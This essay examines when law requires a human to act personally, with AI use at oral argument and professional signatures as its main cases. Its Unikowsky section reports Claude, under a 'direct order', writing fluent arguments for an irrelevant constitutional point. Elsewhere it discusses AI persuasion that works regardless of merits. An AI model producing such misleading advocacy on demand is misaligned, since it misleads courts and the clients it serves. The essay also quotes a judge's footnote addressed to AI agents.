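# Which professional acts should require a human to perform them in person

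## What does it mean to say that an act cannot be delegated?

Most professional work can be delegated. A partner in a law firm can give research to an associate, and an auditor can send juniors to count the stock, as long as the work is good. For a smaller group of acts, law or professional ethics requires a particular person, or a particular kind of person, to perform the act themselves. Witnesses give their own evidence, and judges decide the cases they have heard. These requirements are personal-performance rules, meaning that the act counts, or is lawful, only if that person does it. Most such rules are much older than any machine that could do the acts they cover.

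Rules about delegation can draw fine distinctions, as they do in surgery. Under guidance from the American College of Surgeons (2016), a surgeon who has finished the critical part of an operation may leave a qualified colleague to close the wound and start another operation, as long as the patient knows. The same surgeon may not send an unannounced colleague to do the whole operation. Under the American Medical Association's *Substitution of Surgeon* (2022), patients may accept or refuse a substitute, and an older version of that opinion called a surgeon who allowed an undisclosed substitute "deceitful". Lack of skill cannot be the only objection, because the substitute might be the better surgeon.

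The College's guidance also shows how confusing the vocabulary can be. Within a few lines, it allows the surgeon to delegate parts of the operation, states that the surgeon's personal responsibility "cannot be delegated", and requires the surgeon to take an active part in every critical stage. The last two statements sound alike, but being responsible for an operation is different from taking part in it.

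### Three meanings of "non-delegable"

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. It can therefore transfer the work, the power to decide, or liability for the outcome, and lawyers use "non-delegable" to describe obstacles to transferring any one of these.

In liability law, a duty that cannot be delegated stays with its original holder even when someone else does the work. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Essex and suffered a serious brain injury. The county council was responsible for the school, but the swimming teacher and the lifeguard came from an outside contractor, and English law does not ordinarily make anyone pay for an independent contractor's carelessness. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the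 UK Supreme Court held that the council could still be liable. Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, based such a duty on the girl's vulnerability and on the school's custody of her, which it had passed to someone else for the length of the lesson. He wrote that the work involved in a duty like this "may well be delegable, and usually is".

He drew on a 1938 case about a coal mine, in which Lord Macmillan went further, saying that a mine owner without technical training not only may but must use a qualified employee to meet the duty of safety, and remains liable for the result. So a non-delegable duty, in this liability sense, can require delegation. Such a duty determines who is liable but not who does the work, so on that logic a machine could do the work without shifting the liability.

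Public lawyers use "delegate" in a different sense, to mean passing on a power that somebody entrusted to you. Their maxim is *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate cannot delegate. In *From Delegatus to the Duty to Make Law* (1987), Keyes traces it to Bracton, the thirteenth-century English legal writer, who applied it to judges holding the king's power and to attorneys acting for clients. The reasoning was that whoever granted the power had chosen the holder for personal qualities, and that sub-delegation, handing the power on again, defeats that choice.

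The holder of a power can delegate the paperwork but must keep the judgment. In Montreal, for example, the legislature had given the city council the power to license places that sold alcohol, and the council passed a by-law requiring the police director's approval for every licence. The Supreme Court of Canada struck the by-law down in 1959, and one of the judges objected that it gave the director no standard to decide by. In 1953 the same court had let a city clerk issue late-opening permits to service stations in rotation from a list, because the council had set the procedure itself. But it had not let the clerk decide, on whatever evidence satisfied him, who should come off the list.

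The maxim is also weaker than it sounds. In the classic article on it, *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, Willis (1943) treated it as a guide to reading statutes. A court reads in the word "personally" after the name of the authority unless the statute's purpose suggests otherwise, as it often does. An inspector with a statutory power to procure food samples did not have to go to the shop himself, and courts accept that civil servants make many decisions in a minister's name. Willis's cases also show when relying on someone else's opinion becomes delegation. A county council that licensed cinemas could not forbid every film that the British Board of Film Censors had not passed, because that left the decision to the Board, but it could lawfully adopt the Board's view as its normal rule if it kept the right to waive the condition.

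That leaves acts that a person must do with their own hands or voice, which personal-performance rules govern. The common law presumes instead that someone who acts through another acts himself. *Secretarial practice*, a handbook for company secretaries, cites an 1886 decision that an agent could sign a company's founding documents for a subscriber, because courts should not narrow the general rule "unless the Statute makes a personal signature indispensable". Contracts for personal services are the familiar exception. Although a coal merchant can send any driver with the coal, a soprano whom an opera house has engaged by name cannot send another soprano, however good, and if she dies her heirs do not owe the house a performance.

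The consequences of delegating also differ. Essex council did nothing wrong by hiring a contractor, and faced a claim only because the lesson went badly. Montreal's by-law was void even if the police director would have chosen the licensees wisely. A soprano who sends a friend to sing in her place has broken her contract, even if the audience enjoys the performance.

So being unable to delegate responsibility for an act does not have to mean that you must perform it yourself. The College of Surgeons holds both views about the critical stages of an operation, but the requirement to perform them in person needs a separate argument. The need for somebody to be liable supports only the rule in the swimming case, which allows someone else to do the work.

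### What "a human, in person" requires

Personal-performance rules vary a good deal. Requiring a human to act in person can involve five separate demands, and a rule may impose one of them without the others.

A rule that an act cannot be delegated may require only that a natural person, meaning any human being, perform it. For example, United States patent law accepts only humans as inventors. The inventor needs no licence, can work anywhere, and can use any tool, including AI, as long as a human conceived the invention.

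A requirement that a licensed person perform the act is narrower, but it doesn't specify which licensed person. Under the College of Surgeons' definition, the colleague who closes the wound can be any licensed practitioner with enough training and the hospital's approval.

Other rules name particular people. In an English case of 1842, a statute for building a bridge required at least three of the trustees, or their clerk, to sign a notice. A clerk who worked for the trustees' clerks signed it instead, and the court held the notice insufficient. The rule did not depend on professional qualifications, and the right signatory could have signed at home. Some rules require both a licence and a particular person. MDedge discusses a Pennsylvania ruling that the duty to obtain a patient's informed consent "belongs solely to the physician".

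Co-presence means being in the same place, at the same time, as the person the act concerns. The College of Surgeons defines "physically present" as being in the same room as the patient, and "immediately available" as reachable by pager or similar means and able to return at once. When a colleague closes the wound for the named surgeon, the colleague must be physically present, but the named surgeon usually only has to be immediately available.

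The last demand is that the person perform the act unaided, without help in the moment from another person or a machine. In late 2026 Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, caught a lawyer typing her questions into a chatbot during a hearing and reading the answers back to her (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*; Wilkins, 2026, *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*). The lawyer failed this demand even though he met the other four, being human, licensed, his client's own counsel and in the room. The judge's new rule also forbids people who represent themselves, and who have no licence, to use AI during argument or trial.

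Separating the demands matters because a good argument for one may not support another. If patients recover better with somebody at the bedside, that is a reason to require co-presence, and perhaps a natural person, but not to forbid that person from using a machine's advice. If the worry is that an adviser may be untrained, requiring a licence is enough, without also requiring a particular named person.

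### The reasons people give

Seven reasons come up again and again across the professions.

- Competence: clients usually cannot judge the quality of expert work for themselves, and Haupt (2019), in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, describes assuring it as the core purpose of professional licensing.
- Accountability: somebody should have to explain the act, and to pay or lose a licence if it goes wrong.
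- Demonstrated comprehension: a person who does the act, especially under questioning, shows that they have understood the matter.
- Presence: a patient, a defendant or a grieving family may need another human being there, or may have a claim to one.
- Authority: people whom a decision binds have a right to get it from whoever the law empowered to make it, which was Lord Denman's ground for rejecting the notice in the bridge case.
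- Keeping skills alive: practitioners who stop doing an act lose the ability to do it, and beginners who never do it do not acquire one.
- Protecting a profession's income: reserving an act to members keeps competitors out, a motive that professions seldom state and critics of licensing often suspect.

These can conflict within a single rule. Keyes found that the maxim against sub-delegation originally protected the person who had conferred the power, and that judges later used it mainly to protect the public from arbitrary or unequal treatment. Its wording hardly changed. A rule that has lost its original justification may have gained a better one, or may just have persisted without one.

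### Two kinds of reason, and a test

An instrumental reason for requiring a human rests on the results the rule produces. Competence is the clearest example. If a licensed engineer must check a bridge so that it will stand, anything else that makes bridges stand equally well weakens the reason. A constitutive reason is that the act would no longer be the same act if a machine did it. For example, an assistant may write a more graceful apology than the offender could, but the injured person has not received an apology from the offender unless the offender makes it his own.

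The seven reasons do not sort neatly into these two kinds. Someone who says that a doctor should break bad news face to face may mean that patients understand it better that way, which is an instrumental claim that can be tested. Or they may mean that a patient who learns from a screen that she is dying has been abandoned at that moment, even if she understands every word. Accountability, too, can matter because it deters carelessness or because the person affected is owed an answer.

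The weakness of constitutive reasons is that they are easy to invent. Anybody can define a legal opinion as something only a lawyer can give, and conclude that a machine cannot give one. Even if the definition is correct, it doesn't explain why a client should want the lawyer's opinion rather than an equally accurate analysis from a machine. A constitutive reason is worth having only if it explains this.

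Simon Friis and James Riley tested a version of the distinction in a 2025 survey of 2,357 American adults, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Respondents rated samples of 940 occupations twice, once for current AI and once for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. According to the abstract of *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), 12% of occupations stayed off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. Clergy scored highest for repugnance, at 5.91 on a seven-point scale, with childcare workers close behind. Administrative law judges came fourth at 5.62 and athletes fifth, while file clerks scored 2.17.

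So most of the resistance that the survey could classify was instrumental, and it gave way when performance improved. The athletes are a useful check on the remainder, because the reason for requiring a human is about as clearly constitutive as one could find. A motorcycle covers the marathon course faster than any runner, but nobody thinks it has won the race. The judges less obviously belong in the same class. Revulsion is evidence that people hold a principle, but not that the principle is sound. The survey also covered whole occupations, whereas a personal-performance rule usually covers a single act within one.

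The imagined AI in that survey resembles the equal-performance assumption, which is that an AI system does the act at least as well as a competent professional. The assumption is used to test how much of a reason for requiring a human remains. "As well" must cover only what one could check without knowing who or what did the work, such as whether the diagnosis was right or the answer addressed the question. If it included having a human do the work, no machine could qualify and the test would be useless.

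The assumption is no longer far-fetched, because AI systems now do much professional work at expert level, although whole jobs are still harder for them. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. The best two scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier trial by a colleague. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models yet met the standard for an employee. But a rule requiring personal performance typically covers a single act, and AI can match people at one act much sooner than at a whole job.

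Economists have begun to separate the two questions. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, had language models rate whether AI could complete each of 99,157 small pieces of work alone to a professional standard. They asked separately whether a person kept the advantage because the work needed physical presence, interpersonal trust, legal or institutional authority, or tacit expert judgment. Once AI performs as well as a person, tacit judgment is no longer a reason to require a human, since it is a kind of performance. Legal authority is often an advantage only because some rule already reserves the act to a person, so it cannot by itself justify the rule. Presence and trust are still harder to dismiss, because part of what people value in them may be that the other party is human.

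## Must a lawyer answer the judge without a machine's help?

Under the Legal Services Act 2007, it is an offence in England to address a court on someone else's behalf, known as exercising a right of audience, without authorisation or an exemption. American courts similarly control who may represent others by admitting lawyers to practise before them. In both countries people may also speak for themselves. A US federal statute lets parties conduct their own cases "personally or by counsel", and in *Faretta v. California* (1975) the Supreme Court held that criminal defendants have a constitutional right to do so. US federal courts hear a company only through a licensed lawyer, while English courts can let an employee speak for it.

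None of these rules settles how much help the speaker may have while speaking, which depends partly on what oral argument is for. The judge has usually read the briefs, the parties' written arguments, before the hearing. A federal appeals court may skip the hearing if the judges agree that it would not significantly help them decide. When there is a hearing, it consists mostly of questions. Ho and Martin observe in *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) that judges often use these to probe what the parties have under-briefed or avoided. Judges also invent hypothetical cases to test how far a proposed rule would reach. They press lawyers to give up weak points, and courts generally hold a party to what its lawyer concedes.

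### The hearing in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel*

Tom Applewhite, the lawyer Judge Rosenstengel caught reading from a chatbot, represented Darren Huffman, who accused his former employer of failing to accommodate his disability and retaliating against him. At an early question, Applewhite asked for a moment because he was "just writing notes" into a system that "pulls up my record for me". According to the passages of her order that Wilkins quotes, the judge appreciated the importance of accuracy and agreed. Applewhite then read most of his answer from the device, and did much the same with later questions. Raw Story's *'Almost entirely dependent'* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, reports that some of the silences lasted 20 to 30 seconds. When the judge asked whether he was using AI, he admitted it. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using it.

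In an order of 30 November 2026, Rosenstengel objected that Applewhite had shown no sign of checking whether the answers were accurate or served his client. She added that chatbots hold no law licence and lack the "embodied human knowledge and experience" that a lawyer's judgment requires (quoted in Oduah, *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*, 2026). She also found relying on them at odds with the purpose of oral advocacy, which she saw as a live exchange.

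The judge objected to how Applewhite had arrived at his answers. Davis quotes her as saying that he had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI". She did not find that any answer was wrong, and she called him capable and imposed no sanction. She dismissed the suit on grounds that she described as unrelated to AI.

Rosenstengel changed the rules of her courtroom instead of punishing Applewhite. No lawyer or self-represented litigant may now "use AI when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial". The rule covers only people who appear before her, and they may still use AI to prepare. But it is much wider than the incident in one respect, because "during trial" is not limited to speaking. Read literally, the rule would stop a colleague at the lawyers' table from running an AI search of yesterday's testimony. It has no exception for searching, although Rosenstengel had criticised Applewhite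 for going beyond a search of the record.

In his defence, Applewhite told the judge that he had made sure the night before that the system drew on his records accurately, and that he had prepared to address her in this way, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国一律师打官司照着AI回答内容辩护，气得法官修改法庭准则* (2026). He later told Reuters that the system worked offline from ten years of his own case records, made him a better lawyer, and helped workers take on companies with more resources. Checking a system the night before is a real precaution, but it cannot show that the next answer will be right, or wise for this client. To judge that, somebody has to read the answer critically before saying it.

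New York judges had raised a different objection in March 2025. Jerome Dewald, who had no lawyer, was appealing in an employment dispute, and the court had given him permission to play a video. In it, a young man began to address the panel. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether this was Dewald's counsel, and Dewald replied that he had generated the man with AI. She stopped the video and told him that he should have disclosed this when he asked to play it, and that she did not appreciate being misled. An actor reading the same script would have misled the court in the same way, though an actor in the room could have taken questions and the video could not. Disclosure would have largely fixed the problem with Dewald's video. Applewhite's system could take questions, and he was open about using it once the judge asked, but his openness did not help him.

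### A robot lawyer at the Supreme Court

In January 2023 the company DoNotPay offered $1,000,000 to anyone with a case before the US Supreme Court who would wear earphones and repeat whatever its "robot lawyer" told them to say. Nobody took up the offer. In July 2025 Adam Unikowsky, who argues before that court for the firm Jenner & Block, tested the idea on one of his own cases.

Unikowsky explains in *Automating oral argument* that he gave Claude Opus 4, an AI model from Anthropic, the briefs and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a civil rights case he had argued in October 2024 and won. He added a few tips on advocacy, then asked it the questions the justices had asked him. A synthetic version of his voice read out the answers, and he spliced them into the court's recording between the justices' questions.

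A Supreme Court attorney who tested an AI version of his own argument concluded that a robot lawyer "would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate". Claude's answers were clear and responsive, and a few contained arguments he had not thought of, although it sometimes missed the point of a question. In Law360's *Top Supreme Court Atty Touts AI Version Of Own Argument* (2025), he said many of the answers were "as good or better than mine".

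That is one lawyer's opinion of one performance. No independent graders compared the two transcripts without knowing which was which. Unikowsky also tidied the transcript and the audio, and left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers. The omission matters because the justices had based their follow-up questions on Unikowsky's answers, so Claude never had to defend its own answers to a judge who had just heard them. The real argument had also been public for months before the model's release, so its training data may have included the transcript.

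Ho and Martin have since repeated the exercise with a newer model on *TikTok v. Garland*, a case from the federal appeals court in Washington. One question required the government to distinguish a precedent on the right to receive foreign speech. The model's first answer contained arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after a judge pressed him. But when Ho and Martin planted a false account of another precedent in a question, the model's answer relied on it. They also cite a better-controlled test of written answers, in which contract law professors compared AI answers with those of fellow professors without knowing who wrote them, and preferred the AI answers roughly 75% of the time.

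On this evidence, it's reasonable to assume equal performance on questions that the briefs and precedents can answer, but less safe on questions that rest on a mistake. Unikowsky's own post contains an example of such a question, though he offers it as a strength. He asked Claude for three ways the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his side, although the amendment has nothing to do with the case. Claude did not comply at first, but produced three fluent paragraphs after he told it this was a direct order. He is probably right that these were better than anything a lawyer could invent on the spot, but a good advocate would have told the court that the amendment did not help.

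### The case for letting it speak

Unikowsky wants courts to allow AI argument in either form, with the machine at the podium or with a lawyer repeating what it whispers. Better advocacy is his main reason, especially for people with weak lawyers or none. He adds that AI would level the field. Suppose one side's lawyer would score 7 out of 10 and the other's 4, and that with AI both would score 8. The court then hears better arguments from both sides, and the gap between the lawyers no longer distracts it from the law. The arithmetic depends on both sides having equally good systems, and a rich company could presumably buy a better one. Still, a company can already buy better lawyers, and an employee with a decent chatbot may be closer to it than an employee without one. A self-represented litigant in California used only AI tools to overturn a $55,000 judgment on appeal, according to the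 American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Help You Win in Court?*

The argument from autonomy is more mixed. Courts are reluctant to disqualify a litigant's chosen lawyer, and they rarely step in when people represent themselves badly. Unikowsky infers that courts should also respect a litigant's choice of AI. But autonomy has never let litigants choose just anyone to argue for them, and courts turn away unlicensed friends. It supports the narrower claim that people who speak for themselves may decide where their words come from. Nobody stops a defendant, for example, from reading out a statement that a cousin drafted.

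Unikowsky also thinks the risk is low, because most appellate lawyers agree that briefs matter more than oral argument. But if oral argument seldom decides a case, AI at the podium would also do less good than his first argument suggests.

His actual proposal is a modest pilot. A court would let only self-represented litigants use AI at oral argument, as they see fit, and could require them to instruct the system to cite only cases in the briefs. That would guard against invented cases, but not against the false premise that led the model into error in the TikTok test. Rosenstengel's rule, by contrast, forbids these litigants to use AI.

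### Testing the objections

The most familiar worry is that the machine will make errors. Ho and Martin mention a database of more than 1,800 legal decisions that discuss alleged or established AI fabrications. Unikowsky replies that hallucination matters less at argument, because advocates are not supposed to raise new cases or facts and the model works from documents it has been given. He adds that lawyers misunderstand questions and sometimes say "no" when they mean "yes". The harder problem is the lack of time to check answers. White & Case (2026), an international law firm, describes a trial where it used a closed AI platform that linked each response to its source documents, and people reviewed the output in several layers. Nobody can do that in the seconds after a judge's question. But under the equal-performance assumption, the machine's unchecked answer is as reliable as the lawyer's,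 so this objection no longer applies.

The objection about dialogue is harder to pin down. One version comes from Above the Law's *You Can Replace Supreme Court Lawyers With AI Now. Honestly, That Tracks*, a 2025 reply to Unikowsky by the legal journalist Joe Patrice. If the briefs do most of the work, Patrice argues, the value of oral argument must lie in its unrehearsed, personal qualities, such as the hesitation before a tough hypothetical that exposes a weak point. There is something in this, but hesitation is a poor instrument. A nervous lawyer with a strong case hesitates too, and a practised one with a weak case does not. An opponent is also in the room, with every incentive to point out the weakness. (How much a fluent answer proves about the speaker's understanding is a separate matter.)

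Patrice makes a better point about people without lawyers. A conscientious judge who sees that a litigant is confused will often adjust the questions to draw out an answer that helps them, but a confident machine answer gives the judge no cue to do so. Some litigants would lose that help, which has to be weighed against what others would gain. Running Unikowsky's pilot could measure both.

The strongest of Rosenstengel's grounds is the client's interests. Suppose she had asked Applewhite whether Huffman would drop one claim if she let the other proceed. The right answer depends on what Huffman wants, and a lawyer who reads out "yes" from a screen may have given the claim away. A model with the whole file might predict Huffman's wishes quite well, but better predictions would not give it the authority to concede a claim, so this objection holds even under the equal-performance assumption.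 It requires the lawyer to consider the answer and decide to adopt it before speaking, but it allows a machine to compose that answer. It has even less force against people who represent themselves, since the client is the one answering.

A chatbot has no licence, but neither does a textbook, and Applewhite did have one. Under current licensing rules, the lack of a licence is a reason to bar Unikowsky's laptop from arguing alone on someone else's behalf. It is not a reason to bar a licensed lawyer from consulting the laptop, still less a self-represented litigant, who needs no licence to speak.

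All these objections weaken or stay the same as AI improves, but the worry about persuasion gets stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If a system can persuade people regardless of the merits of a case, a court has reason to keep it away from the judge.

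But a judge is harder to sway than a donor, because the judge hears an opponent and can reread the written arguments. It also matters whether an advocate persuades through the content of the arguments or their presentation. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to test this when the judge is itself an AI. Models argue both sides of 15 appellate disputes that divided the real judges, sometimes with a summary of the arguments the parties' lawyers made and sometimes without. If the summary helps the weaker advocates catch up, the AI judge was responding to content, and if the gap stays, to presentation. If a similar test showed that human judges favoured AI advocates for their presentation alone, that would be a good reason to restrict such systems. Even then, a ban on live use would be badly aimed, because AI can write the briefs, which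 matter more to the outcome and which Rosenstengel's rule does not cover.

### Why not ask the chatbot directly?

A reader of Unikowsky's post wondered whether his experiment counted in favor of AI or against oral argument. If judges could get equally good answers by giving the record to a chatbot, the reader asked, shouldn't they do that and save time?

A judge could use a machine instead of a lawyer to find out where a document appears in the record or how two precedents differ. But the judge would still have to know what to ask. When Ho and Martin had a model draft questions for a panel, their audience at a judicial conference split over which of two questions a human had written. But the model spread its questions in proportion to how much the briefs covered each issue, so it tended to miss issues the parties had avoided. In *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues tested AI systems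 that played a Supreme Court justice so that lawyers could practise. The systems asked realistic questions but almost never posed hypotheticals. When an advocate switched sides in the middle of the argument, they detected it less than 10% of the time. The models tested included GPT-4o, from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

A private session with a chatbot would also leave out the other side. The model in the TikTok test went along with a false account of a precedent. If a judge made that mistake alone in chambers, nobody would be there to object, but at a hearing the party it hurt would object at once.

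Other questions have no answer in the record. Only Huffman can decide whether to give up a claim, and only U.S. Steel can decide which of two rules it would prefer. Until someone with authority decides, a chatbot has nothing to retrieve. The reader's question therefore seriously weakens the idea that oral argument exists to supply information, but it does much less to weaken the idea that argument commits the parties and lets each of them openly contest the judge's reading of the case. Those purposes require a person who can speak for the party and stand behind the answer, but they don't require that person to have thought of the words unaided.

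### Notes, whispers and search tools

Lawyers have rarely argued without help. Associates prepare binders for them, and juniors pass them notes. English courts usually let people without lawyers bring a helper too, called a "McKenzie friend" after a 1970 divorce case. The friend needs no legal qualification and may take notes and quietly give advice during the hearing, but may not address the court without permission.

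A chatbot can do the work of any of these helpers. When it finds a page number, it does the job of a binder, only faster. When it suggests a point that the lawyer weighs and rephrases, it acts much like a junior whispering advice. Applewhite used it for nearly every answer and largely read the answers out. A senior lawyer who repeated a junior's whispers that much would annoy a judge too, but the judge could solve the problem by inviting the junior to the podium, which isn't possible with a chatbot. The junior is licensed, owes duties to the client and the court, and can answer the next question.

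That difference is a good reason to object to a lawyer reading out a machine's answers wholesale, but a weak reason to object to a lawyer consulting one. Rules based on the tool used have trouble separating the two. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reported that Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, banned AI but exempted information from legal search engines. Legal search products have since added generative AI. At the other extreme, the Lake County Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courtroom C-204* (2025), which requires disclosure and other safeguards in one Illinois courtroom, covers any system that generates "text, recommendations, predictions, or decisions".

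A definition that broad could cover the ranked results of an ordinary database search. A rule about conduct would fit Rosenstengel's reasons better. It would let advocates look things up by any means but require them to judge each answer for themselves before giving it.

### Hearings on a screen

Rosenstengel noticed what Applewhite was doing because he typed on a phone in front of her and kept her waiting. Many hearings now take place by video, where a lawyer can read from the same monitor that shows the judge's face. Unikowsky guarantees that "ill-prepared and stressed-out lawyers" already do this. Software can also eliminate the long pauses by transcribing the judge's question as she speaks and putting an answer on the screen without any typing.

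A court could insist on hearings in person, but everyone would have to take the time to travel so that the court could catch a few AI users. It could also ask advocates to confirm that they are not using AI. Lawyers who lie to a judge risk their licences, so the question would probably deter most of them, but self-represented litigants have no licence to lose. Rosenstengel also included a footnote in her order asking any AI agent that read it to caution users who might be lawyers in court. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who reproduced the footnote at Reason, thought it unclear whether this would affect any program's behaviour. Until such a measure works, a ban in remote hearings will depend mainly on the honesty of the people it binds, and those who obey it may face opponents who don't.

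## What does a professional's signature vouch for, and who may give it?

Federal courts safeguard briefs, which Judge Rosenstengel's ban does not cover, by requiring a lawyer to sign them. Engineers, auditors, chief executives and people making wills have to sign documents too. Each signature is an attestation, meaning that the signer formally vouches for something, but what that is varies a great deal.

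A signature can identify a person, bind them, certify a check or record a decision, and most professional signatures do several of these at once. A signature for a parcel shows who received it, but doesn't vouch for its contents. A tenant who signs a lease is bound by every clause, including any she didn't read. A mechanic who initials a lift's inspection card certifies that he inspected the lift. A man who signs his will records that he has decided what it should say.

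### Lawyers' filings

In US federal civil cases, *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer in the case to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, though people without lawyers sign their own. According to *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a guide by the law firm Florida Justice, the signature certifies that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "after a reasonable inquiry", the filing has no improper purpose, its legal arguments have a proper basis, and its factual claims have evidence or a good prospect of it.

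In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that anyone who signs a court paper must first make a reasonable inquiry and can't rely on sincere belief alone. This applies even to a client whose lawyer has also signed. Business Guides published trade directories and planted false entries in them to catch copiers. It told a court, in a paper its president signed, that a rival had copied ten of these entries. A judge's clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten were accurate, so they had not been planted.

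At that time, a signature under the rule certified that the signer "has read" the paper. Since 1993 the rule has required a reasonable inquiry without mentioning reading, though it is hard to see how a lawyer could make that inquiry without reading the paper. Committee notes from 1983 explain that what is reasonable depends on the circumstances, including how much time the lawyer had and whether they relied on another lawyer. The rule therefore sets a standard of care and leaves open how the signer meets it.

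In 1989 the Supreme Court held that a judge could penalise only the individual who had signed, not the law firm, because the rule placed a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" on the signer. The 1993 amendments reversed this. A court must now ordinarily hold the firm jointly responsible, though an individual must still sign.

### Patent papers

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) is stricter about the physical act of signing. It accepts a name typed between two slashes as a signature, but the Code of Federal Regulations requires the person signing to insert it. A secretary may not type it for a patent attorney, even on the attorney's instructions. *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools* (2024), which the USPTO still lists among its *Artificial intelligence resources*, applies the same rule to AI tools. They may not sign in their own name or enter a person's name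 for them. They also may not open an account on the filing system or have one as a member of a lawyer's support staff.

The office allows AI to draft the entire document, and applicants have no general duty to mention this. But whoever signs must have reviewed the contents, and "simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry".

That duty can be heavy. Patent applicants must give the examiner a form listing earlier patents and publications that bear on whether their invention is new. AI can fill this form with hundreds of references with almost no effort. The person who signs it certifies that they have reviewed the form and every item on it, and the patent office expects them to remove what is plainly irrelevant. The signature requirement limits how many references AI can put in front of an examiner, because a person has to read them all first. That limit would be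 less necessary if an AI system picked out only the useful references.

The rule about typing one's own name is harder to defend. The office says it ensures that natural persons oversee what gets filed, but a person can type a name in two seconds without reading the document. The rule does remove an excuse, because an attorney who typed her own name cannot later blame the secretary or the software for filing a paper she never approved.

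In 2026 the office also narrowed who may sign. Since 20 July, patent applicants based abroad have needed a registered US patent practitioner, and the office will not enter a reply without that practitioner's signature, as Karmis (2026) explains in *Requirement for Foreign Applicants to use Patent Practitioner*. The USPTO said the change would help it respond to false certifications and fraud. IP Update's *Ticket to ride* (2026) gives the example of applicants who falsely certify that they qualify for reduced fees. Applicants could already check their own facts, but the office wanted a signer it could penalize. It can discipline practitioners under its rules of professional conduct, whereas an applicant on another continent may be out of reach.

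### The engineer's seal

American engineers mark their plans with a seal as well as a signature. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, whose members are the state licensing boards, publishes *Model Rules* (2022) for states to adopt. These rules forbid engineers to seal plans on subjects in which they lack competence or plans "not prepared under their responsible charge".

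States explain responsible charge in different words. The Wisconsin Administrative Code equates it with direct, personal and active supervision of the preparation of the work. *Ethics Program* (2026), a presentation on North Carolina's rule, lists the authority to change or reject the work as it develops, full professional knowledge of it, and the ability to answer questions about the decisions behind it.

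These rules make the seal a statement about how the plans were produced. If a stranger brings an engineer finished drawings for a footbridge, she generally may not seal them, even if she checks every figure and finds no mistakes, because she did not supervise the design. The Alabama Administrative Code's *Seal On Documents* makes an exception for an engineer who reviews someone else's documents in enough depth to take responsibility for them, but only if another licensed professional prepared them. An AI system has no licence, so on Alabama's wording an engineer who wants to seal its drawings must direct the work as it is done, not just check the result.

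The practical reason for this is that a finished drawing may not show that the designer guessed at the soil conditions or left out a load, and someone who was there when the choices were made is more likely to know. Under the equal-performance assumption, the machine makes those choices as well as a competent engineer, so much of this reason no longer applies. North Carolina's requirement that somebody be able to explain the choices afterwards still does.

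Responsible charge has never required engineers to draw the plans themselves. Unlicensed juniors do much of the work under the engineer's supervision. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, compares AI with those juniors. Writing in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), she advises engineers to "supervise your intern, monitor your AI". She thinks investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer oversaw it properly, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the result. She would use AI for scheduling and correspondence before using it for anything that needs a seal. The comparison is useful but limited. An engineer can supervise three interns closely, but if a system produces forty designs a day, she must either slow it down or seal plans she has barely followed.

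Under the Nebraska Administrative Code's *Use of the Seal*, the seal also helps people identify the professional responsible for the work. It has become less reliable for this because it is easy to copy. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) describes contractors on freelance websites who sell plans bearing fake seals, some invented and some taken from real engineers. Clients and officials often discover the fraud only when they call the engineer named on the plans, who has never heard of the project.

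The council's licensure committee proposed clearer definitions of seals and signatures but conceded that these would not stop the fraud. Its chair suggested replacing the seal with the kind of digital authentication banks use. NCEES's model rules already require a digital signature to be unique to the signer, verifiable, under the signer's sole control, and linked to the file so that any alteration invalidates the signature. Such a signature identifies the signer far better than a rubber stamp does, but it is not evidence that the signer thought about the foundations.

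### Company accounts

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company must each certify its annual and quarterly reports. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud, and certify that they have evaluated them. Nobody expects the chief executive to have added up the figures personally. Someone who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

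So the law already accepts a personal certificate for work that the signer could never repeat. The executive vouches partly for the report and partly for the process that produced it. The signer of the patent form, by contrast, has to look at every item.

Auditors vouch for less than many investors suppose. They give an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's position fairly in all important respects. They base it on tests of samples and offer "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. Countries differ over who should sign. In Britain the partner in charge signs in their own name on behalf of the firm. In the United States the report carries only the firm's signature, but investors can find the partner's name in a separate filing with the audit regulator.

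### Signing for somebody else

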